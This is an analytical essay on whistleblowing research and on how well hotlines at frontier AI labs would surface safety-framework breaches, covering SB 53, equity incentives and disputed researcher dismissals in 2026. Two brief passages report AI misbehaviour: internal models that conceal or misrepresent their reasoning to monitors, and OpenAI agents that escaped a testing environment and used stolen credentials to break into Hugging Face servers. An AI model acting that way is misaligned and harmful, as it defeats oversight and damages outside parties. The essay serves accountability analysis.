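*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) found this in a laboratory game. One player divided a pot of money among others, only some of whom knew its size. These insiders could pay to reveal the size. When the pot was large, doing so helped only the outsiders. About 60% of insiders revealed it when they were the only insider, but only 20% did when there was a second. If two insiders decide independently at that 20% rate, at least one will reveal the size 36% of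 the time, still well below 60%. When the pot was small, revealing its size also benefited the insiders, and having a second insider made no difference.

The players were not risking their careers, but workplace research supports the same conclusion. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) found that the more widely information was known among employees, the less responsible each felt for taking it to managers. The samples were 132 employees and their managers at an electronics company, 163 students and 440 working adults (Maryland Smith Research, *The Science of Open Secrets at Work*, 2019). The effect remained after the researchers controlled for whether people thought it safe and worthwhile to speak. They studied work problems in general, though, and people may feel more responsible for reporting a crime.

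Having an outside firm run the reporting channel may help. *Whistleblowing Intentions of Lower-Level Employees* (Gao, Greenberg and Wong-On-Wing, 2015) found in an experiment that bystanders made people less willing to report, but this effect was smaller when an outside firm ran the channel. People were also more willing to use an outside channel in general, although an earlier experiment had not found this. The study measured intentions, and real witnesses may behave differently.

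These findings suggest that a manager shouldn't assume a widely known problem has already reached the board. They don't imply that companies should let only a few people know about problems. With ten witnesses, each one's chance of reporting would have to fall from 30% to below 3.5% before the group was less likely than a lone witness to produce a report.

### Secrecy

If a company divides a project into compartments so that two people see a problem instead of ten, the chance of a report falls from 97% to 51% in the example where people decide independently. Each of the two also sees less of the project. An engineer may know that a safety test failed but not whether another team repeated it successfully. The engineer would normally ask a colleague, but strict confidentiality rules may forbid it. Without that information, the engineer's report is easier to dismiss, as happened at Theranos.

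Doubt seems to discourage reporting. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, analyzed a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. Among employees who had seen illegal or wasteful activity, those who worried more about whether they had enough proof, or whether the problem was serious enough, were less likely to have reported it. Fear of reprisal did not predict actual reporting once the researchers accounted for other factors, though people who considered anonymity and protection important reported less. If these results apply to secretive workplaces, restricting what employees can see could discourage even those who don't fear reprisal from reporting, because they would be less sure of their proof or of how serious the problem is.

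US intelligence and defense agencies show how internal channels perform when the work is secret. Their employees can report to inspectors general, internal watchdogs who investigate misconduct and retaliation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found several weaknesses in this system:

- **Delay.** GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2019) found that about 85% of the Defense Department inspector general's investigations of reprisals and senior officials' misconduct overran their time limits. The investigations generally met quality goals.
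- **Leaks inside the office.** Between 2016 and 2018, staff with no need to know could open numerous restricted whistleblower records, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdogs Allowed Some Improper Access to Whistleblower Files* (2019).
- **Quality checks.** GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2020) reviewed six intelligence inspectors general. All had some quality standards, but GAO wanted more reviews of whether they handled complaints properly and protected whistleblowers.
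- **Awareness.** GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2024) concluded that the Justice Department and FBI needed to make employees more aware of their rights. Mandatory training didn't tell FBI staff that they could seek a review if they lost a security clearance in retaliation, according to FEDagent's *DOJ, DOJ OIG Must Do More to Educate FBI Workforce*.

An employee who loses a clearance may be unable to do the job at all, so secrecy gives managers an additional way to retaliate.

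Complaints of retaliation rarely succeed. The press article *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation* describes an official review of 190 such cases at six intelligence agencies. The inspector general's office abandoned the review when it was nearly complete. The agencies had found in the whistleblower's favor once, after 742 days. That is a success rate of 0.5%, compared with 1.3% for early claims under Sarbanes-Oxley. At the Sarbanes-Oxley rate, 190 cases would produce two or three wins, so the intelligence agencies may be no worse than listed companies were.

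None of these findings comes from comparing secret agencies with similar open ones, so they can't show how much of the problem secrecy causes. Slow investigations and poor training are common elsewhere, but secrecy makes them harder for outsiders to notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* notes criticism that the agencies' internal processes are too unclear to give potential whistleblowers confidence that they will be protected.

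A company that restricts information by project also has to decide who may hear a report. If hotline staff don't have access to a project, an employee may have to break confidentiality rules to explain what is wrong.

### Shared mission

People who believe in their organization's work may keep quiet to protect it, or speak up because misconduct betrays it. The federal survey offers some evidence for both. Of the 3,770 employees who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, 1,764 told somebody who could act on it, 1,312 told nobody, and 601 told only friends, family, coworkers or someone the survey didn't identify.

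Dungan and colleagues compared the first two groups, of whom 57% had reported. Each additional point on a scale of concern for other people and society raised the odds of reporting by 32%, which would raise a 57% chance to about 64%. Each additional point of loyalty lowered the odds by about 12%, which would reduce a 57% chance to about 54%. Loyalty's effect became only marginally significant when the researchers also controlled for how often the wrongdoing occurred and how much it cost.

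The direction of causation is also uncertain, because employees answered these questions after deciding whether to report. Someone who stayed silent might emphasize loyalty to justify that choice. Earlier experiments by the same researchers help with this problem, because encouraging people to value fairness over loyalty made them more likely to report misconduct in an online marketplace.

The survey measured loyalty by whether people would worry that a report could harm their agency's reputation, their coworkers or their relationships at work. Loyalty in this sense is different from belief in the mission. The scale of concern for others, which measured whether making a difference to society mattered more to people than personal achievement, may be closer to that belief. So an employee who cares most about the people the organization serves may be more likely to report than one who cares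 most about the organization.

In a mission-driven organization, these two concerns can be hard to separate. Suppose a charity worker discovers that a director has exaggerated a program's results. Exposing this could reduce donations and hurt the people the charity helps, so concern for outsiders also becomes a reason to stay silent. The worker is more likely to report the exaggeration if they believe it is keeping money from a better program.

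Comparisons between industries don't settle which effect is stronger. Health care and social assistance companies in ASIC's survey had a median of 0.12 reports per 100 employees, about half the overall figure, but they also had the weakest reporting practices. ACFE's survey includes 82 cases from religious, charitable and social-service organizations, with a median loss of $76,000, against $104,000 overall. Those figures exclude any fraud that loyal staff kept quiet.

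### Stock options

Pay can give employees a reason to protect the company's reputation whether or not they believe in its mission. Suppose an employee has options to buy 1,000 shares at $50 each. False accounts have pushed the price to $80, but the shares would be worth $55 if the truth came out. Exposing the fraud would cut the employee's potential gain from $30,000 to $5,000. Colleagues with options would lose money too, and might blame the person who reported.

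*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) tested whether companies that granted employees more stock options had fewer whistleblowers. It used shareholder lawsuits to identify 663 companies alleged to have misreported their finances between 1996 and 2011, and compared them with companies facing no such allegation. Posner (2016), a lawyer's summary of the study, gives the average grants to ordinary employees as a share of all the company's stock.

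| Companies and period | Options granted, as a share of company stock |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during the misreporting | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Accused companies with a whistleblower, during the misreporting | 1.37% |
| Accused companies without one, during the misreporting | 2.44% |

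Companies without a whistleblower granted 78% more stock options than those with one. Call and colleagues suggest that managers may have used the options to discourage employees from reporting.

The figures fit that explanation but don't establish it. Accused companies already granted more options before the misreporting began, and this earlier difference accounts for more than half of their gap with the comparison companies. Fast-growing companies may both grant more options and face more pressure to exaggerate their results. Giving options to the whole workforce would also be an expensive way to silence the few people who know about a fraud. Call and colleagues describe their own evidence as circumstantial. Sloan (2016) agrees in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* and finds the evidence puzzling in several respects.

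The study also counted reports to regulators and the media, so it can't show whether stock options discourage people from using a hotline. An employee with options might prefer to report internally, which could stop the fraud before it destroys the company's value.

Experiments suggest that the terms of the stock matter. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft paper, asked 211 people how likely they would be to report fraud. Among people who would soon be able to exercise their options, those with options that were already profitable were more willing to report. The reason may be self-interested, since half of the participants who held options said they would sell their stock if they discovered a fraud. Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, found that restrictions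 on selling stock could make managers more likely to report when large rewards were available, but less likely when they were not.

Equity may also give employees a reason to take part in misconduct. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes a study in which companies that gave ordinary staff more options did more to make their results look better through business decisions, such as overproducing inventory or offering customers overly generous credit. The link was stronger in companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the share price, and weaker in companies with more independent boards. This too is an association, and the researchers note that options also encourage extra effort, which may outweigh the harm.

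### Founder control

A founder with most of the voting shares can usually replace directors who disagree. Hotline complaints about the founder that go to the board may therefore reach people who owe the founder their positions. Employees who understand this have less reason to report, and directors who believe a report may still be unable to act on it.

The available figures measure founder control only indirectly. In ACFE's survey, frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Examiners blamed a poor example from leaders for 20% of frauds by owners and executives, compared with 7% of all frauds. But senior people have access to more money, and the survey groups owners with hired executives whom a board could dismiss.

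ASIC found a median of 0.09 reports per 100 employees at unlisted companies and 0.26 at listed ones, with a gap at every company size. Listed and unlisted companies that had to have a whistleblower policy faced the same legal requirements, so those requirements don't explain the gap. Weaker reporting practices at unlisted companies may explain some of it. Not all unlisted companies have a dominant founder. Stubben and Welch similarly found less hotline use at companies whose managers were well protected from shareholders.

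These results all suggest that concentrated control discourages reporting, but the effect probably depends heavily on the founder. A founder who wants to hear about problems can order an investigation the same day, without persuading a committee. If the founder is the problem, employees may need to report to someone outside the company whom the founder can't dismiss.

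## What the evidence predicts for frontier AI labs

The corporate evidence suggests that an AI lab's hotline will handle ordinary misconduct, such as harassment or a false expense claim, about as well as hotlines at other companies of its size. It will probably do worse when a report concerns top executives' decisions under the lab's safety framework. But labs have strengths that most companies lack, including staff who already argue with management about safety.

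### How small, secretive and mission-driven the labs are

Some labs are no longer small. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). In ASIC's survey of Australian companies, only 4% of companies that large had gone a year without a report.

Few of a lab's employees could notice a particular breach of its safety framework. If a dozen employees run a test for dangerous capabilities and three of them interpret the results, the other 5,000 or so may never learn that anything went wrong. A large lab can therefore have as few people able to report such a breach as a small company would.

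Labs are still secretive about their most advanced work. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders can't test these models. But the secrecy is clearly incomplete, since Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates.

Anthropic also has a formal mission because it is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, defines that benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity." In a critical commentary, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the filing plays down both the danger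 of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Staff who joined for the mission may therefore disagree with executives about what it requires.

### What the law requires of labs

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. SpaceX, which owns an AI division, had gone public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Sarbanes-Oxley's audit-committee rule now applies to both companies. Two other laws deal more directly with AI safety.

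| Law | What employees can report | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 301 | Accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing | Let employees complain anonymously under procedures that the audit committee sets |
| California's SB 53 | Dangers that could lead to a catastrophe, and violations of the act | Provide an anonymous internal process, update the reporter monthly and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly |
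| EU whistleblowing directive | Since August 2026, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months |

A skipped safety test isn't an accounting matter, so an audit committee doesn't have to accept a complaint about it. A stock market listing could still help indirectly. If a lab misled investors about its safety practices, an employee might be able to report it to the SEC and qualify for a reward.

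*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had requested, named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to make AI companies more transparent. SB 53 passed a few months later, became law in September 2025, and took effect in January 2026.

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. Large developers must now publish one by law, and California can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They add that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A lab can also rewrite its framework instead of breaking it, which leaves an employee who thinks the revision is reckless with no breach to report. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

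SB 53 also protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may not qualify. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) criticize the law for protecting warnings about danger only if the possible harm exceeds 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who reports that the company has violated the act, for example by not following its own framework, doesn't have to show that harm on that scale is possible.

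Sayidali and colleagues prefer a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026, he and another senator proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill that would provide nearly identical protections and extend them to contractors.

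### Whether staff would see a breach and report it

Two hypothetical cases show which corporate findings are likely to apply to labs. In the first, an engineer who is behind schedule skips a test that the framework requires and records it as done. In the second, the lab runs the test and gets an ambiguous result. Top executives decide the model hasn't crossed the danger threshold and release it.

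The skipped test resembles the clerk's false invoice. A colleague who knows nobody ran the test can recognize the false record, while an auditor who sees only the paperwork probably can't. Employees' main advantage over auditors should therefore carry over to labs.

It is much harder to tell whether the executives in the second case broke a promise. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and companies often defined thresholds with words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure them. The scores cover only what companies had written by 2025, not what labs do in practice or how much their frameworks have improved since.

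Vague thresholds will probably make employees less willing to report, since US federal employees who doubted their proof were less likely to report. At a lab, even a witness who knows all the facts may not know whether they amount to a breach. The reporting rate for ambiguous test results could well be below the 40% to 72% that the employee surveys found for misconduct in general.

AI models may also hide problems. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or misrepresent it to the people monitoring them. A lab could then release a model that breaches its framework without any employee knowing. Accountants face false records too, but someone at the company usually knows who falsified them.

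Employees who own shares in their company have a financial reason to keep quiet. Cameron reports that Anthropic's employees held options on about 1.8 billion shares, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion shares in other forms of equity. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, these were worth over $270 billion. By one outside estimate, as many as 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each. If news of a safety breach cut the share price by 10%, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million, and so might many of their colleagues.

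The same wealth could make other employees more willing to report. Someone who has sold $10 million in shares can afford to lose a salary, unlike most corporate whistleblowers. Shares that an employee can't yet sell, or could lose on leaving, are more likely to discourage reporting. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His case shows that the risk of losing equity doesn't silence everyone, but it doesn't show how many others signed.

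Lab employees will probably take most concerns to a manager first, as employees do elsewhere. At labs where staff also argue about safety in meetings and internal messages, the hotline may receive a smaller share of concerns than at other companies.

### Who would receive and investigate the report

A report about the skipped test has a good chance of reaching somebody independent. The engineer's superiors may be embarrassed, but the chief executive has little reason to protect the engineer, and the company needs to know whether its model is safe. Most corporate hotline reports likewise accuse someone who has bosses of their own.

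Reports about the ambiguous result are more like the warnings at Theranos or Barclays, because they criticize the people who run the company. SB 53 deals with part of this problem. The company must share reports with its officers and directors each quarter, but it doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The law still lets the company decide who reads the report first and who investigates it.

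The directors' independence also matters. At Anthropic, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can elect and remove a group of directors who will make up a majority of the board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Nasdaq therefore treats Anthropic as a "controlled company," which exempts it from some rules on independent directors but not from the audit-committee rule. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Even so, directors the trust elects should have less reason to protect the chief executive than the Theranos board had to protect Elizabeth Holmes.

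The board may not learn anything new from the report, because the executives may have already shown the directors the ambiguous result and explained why they planned to release the model anyway. Corporate hotlines are useful mainly because they bring hidden facts to people who can act on them. When the people in charge already know the facts and disagree with the employee about what they mean, a better channel won't change the decision unless it reaches someone who can overrule them.

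The investigation would also be harder. Companies substantiate allegations about misuse of assets far more often than those about discrimination, where investigators must judge people's reasons. An allegation that a test was skipped should be closer to the first group, because computer logs can show whether the test ran. But competent researchers may disagree on the technical question of whether a result was dangerous enough to stop a release. US rules on research misconduct exclude differences of opinion, and a lab's investigator might dismiss a report about such a result on the same ground.

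Few labs had described who would carry out such an investigation. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also 0%, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Outside evaluators could fill this gap because they have the technical skills and don't report to the lab's executives. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) reports that the agreement AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 included a commitment to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

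### Whether the lab would act in time

Companies usually act on substantiated reports, but disciplining or training an employee costs little. A framework breach may require a lab to delay a product. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. If a delay reduced revenue by 5% for one month, Anthropic would lose about $280 million, or 280 times the maximum fine for one violation under SB 53. The fine alone therefore gives a lab little reason to delay, though bad publicity or a regulator's investigation could cost it much more than the fine.

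Frameworks also leave executives a lot of discretion. Most of the 12 companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and several measured risk relative to what competitors were doing. Even if an investigator agreed with everything in an employee's report, executives could still release the model without breaking the framework.

Delay matters more for labs than for most companies. A corporate investigation that takes six or seven weeks can still prevent most of the loss from a fraud that would otherwise last a year or more, but a lab may release a model within days of deciding to. If directors see reports only once a quarter, a report that arrives at a random time will take about six weeks on average to reach them.

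Harm can also occur before a release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. A hotline could have helped if an employee had noticed weaknesses in the testing environment before the escape, but it would have been too slow afterward.

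Stubben and Welch's finding that companies with more reports face fewer lawsuits is also of limited use for labs. Lawsuits usually involve someone who has already been harmed. A safety framework is meant to prevent events that haven't happened yet, so a lab could breach it for years without anyone having grounds to sue. The absence of lawsuits would then be weak evidence that the lab is safe or that its hotline works.

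The table gives invented probabilities for each link in the two cases, to show how the differences add up.

| Link | Engineer skips a required test | Executives release a model after an ambiguous result | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 0.8 | 0.6 | Vague thresholds |
| Reported | 0.6 | 0.4 | Doubt and fear |
| Reaches someone independent | 0.9 | 0.5 | Executives may control the response |
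| Investigated | 0.8 | 0.5 | Experts disagree |
| Acted on | 0.8 | 0.3 | Cost of a delay |
| All five | 28% | 2% | |

With these numbers, the hotline is about 15 times as likely to correct the engineer's breach as the executives'. If the second report always went to an independent director with an outside expert, the third and fourth probabilities might both rise to 0.9. The chance of correcting the executives' breach would then triple to about 6%, which is still low because few employees would report the decision and the lab would seldom reverse it.

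### What a year without reports would show

A lab's board might take comfort from a year in which nobody reported a breach of the framework. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees and receives 1.65 reports per 100 employees, the median in NAVEX's data. That is about 50 reports a year. If 1% of them concern the framework, the lab should expect about half a report of that kind a year. If reports arrive independently of one another,

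P(no framework reports in a year) = e^(−3,000 × 0.0165 × 0.01) = e^(−0.495) ≈ 61%

The lab would therefore receive no framework reports in about three years out of five, even though employees were reporting as usual. Nobody knows what share of reports concern safety frameworks, so the table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The last row uses 4%, roughly the share of accounting reports in the median organization.

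| Employees | Reports per 100 employees | Share about the framework | Framework reports expected in a year | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.65 | 1% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 5,300 | 1.65 | 1% | 0.9 | 42% |
| 5,300 | 0.22 (Australian median) | 1% | 0.1 | 89% |
| 5,300 | 1.65 | 4% | 3.5 | 3% |

For a lab of Anthropic's size, a year with no framework reports would be unremarkable if they normally make up only 1% of all reports, but a warning sign if they are normally as common as accounting reports. Several people may report the same incident, and for the same average number of reports, this clustering makes years with none more common than the table suggests.

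Silence also provides only limited reassurance that no breach occurred. Suppose a director thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and that an employee would report such a breach through the hotline 30% of the time. After a year with no framework reports, the director should lower the estimate only to about 7%:

P(breach | no reports) = (0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%

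If employees would report a breach 80% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 2%. The same silence is therefore much more reassuring at a lab where the directors have independent evidence that employees trust the hotline. (The calculation assumes that mistaken reports are equally likely whether or not there has been a breach.)

Directors can learn even less about a single team from the number of reports. At the median rate, a team of 30 model testers would make about one report every two years on all subjects combined, including pay and harassment. Directors who want to know whether the team's concerns reach management would learn more by asking its members.

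### The dismissals at OpenAI

Events in 2026 allow a rough check on some of these predictions. On October 1, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety. They disputed the company's account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

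Korbak said OpenAI told him he lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. According to Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and sides with the researchers, Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

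OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It didn't publish details that would let outsiders check either account. A lab has legitimate reasons to protect confidential information, and an employee can hold sincere safety concerns and still break the rules. OpenAI may also have enforced those rules more strictly because of what the researchers were saying.

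The dispute concerns contact with outsiders, and neither side describes a hotline report, so the case doesn't directly test a hotline. But it fits the corporate evidence that outsiders can rarely tell whether a dismissal was retaliation. It also exposes a gap in SB 53, which protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can deal with the problem, but not to a private evaluator such as METR, even if the company has hired it to investigate.

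The dismissals could make colleagues more cautious even if they don't know which account is true. The three researchers said they feared the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, employees will share less with evaluators, who may be best able to judge a technical concern. Evaluators could check this by comparing how freely staff answer their questions before and after the dismissals.

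Sayidali and colleagues report an earlier dispute at OpenAI in January, in which the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Four contested dismissals can't show how often labs retaliate, since cases in which managers welcomed a complaint would rarely reach the press.

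### Staff who took their fears to a reporter

Many of the people who spoke to Mills in November 2026 thought that some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Some thought the companies should stop training new models. Employees who knew the risks of releasing these models said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives did not realize how serious the risks had become.

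OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back a model even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work.

Mills found two dozen people who would describe fears about safety. The corporate evidence would predict this if employees doubt that reporting internally will change anything. Many of these sources may have tried internal channels first, as many other external whistleblowers do, but Mills doesn't say how many had or how many were current employees. People who were satisfied with the company's response also had less reason to talk to her, so the article doesn't show that most staff share these fears.

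A hotline is of limited use for fears like these. Executives at both companies already know that advanced models are difficult to control and have said so publicly. The employees mostly disagree with them about how to respond, and neither company appears to be breaking its framework merely by training a powerful model.

### Why labs might do better than other companies

The strongest argument for optimism is that lab employees seem unusually willing to raise safety concerns and have unusual access to the people in charge. Mills's sources describe debates inside both companies about whether to release models and even whether to train them. Balesni said he had worked with OpenAI's top executives and board on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable. Few junior employees at Wells Fargo or Wirecard could have done anything similar. The dismissed researchers also said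 OpenAI's culture had encouraged open disagreement, although they feared that culture was now in danger.

Skilled AI researchers can also find other work more easily than most employees, so dismissal is less of a threat. A good outside offer might encourage someone to report a problem, or to leave without saying why. None of the corporate studies isolates this effect. A lab could learn about it by asking departing employees whether they saw any safety problems they didn't report.

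A stated commitment to safety could encourage employees to report problems. It attracts people who care about the public, and federal employees who put more weight on helping society were more likely to report wrongdoing. It also gives employees a published promise to cite when they object. But belief in a mission, which Theranos staff also had, may not lead employees to speak up. If they come to think that the world is safer when their own lab stays ahead of its rivals, they may keep quiet about a breach because reporting it could slow the lab down.

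These strengths mostly help with the first two links, seeing a problem and reporting it. They do less to ensure that someone independent investigates or that executives accept a costly finding. Anthropic's decision to delay training would count as success at the last link if an employee's report prompted it, but the company hasn't said whether one did.
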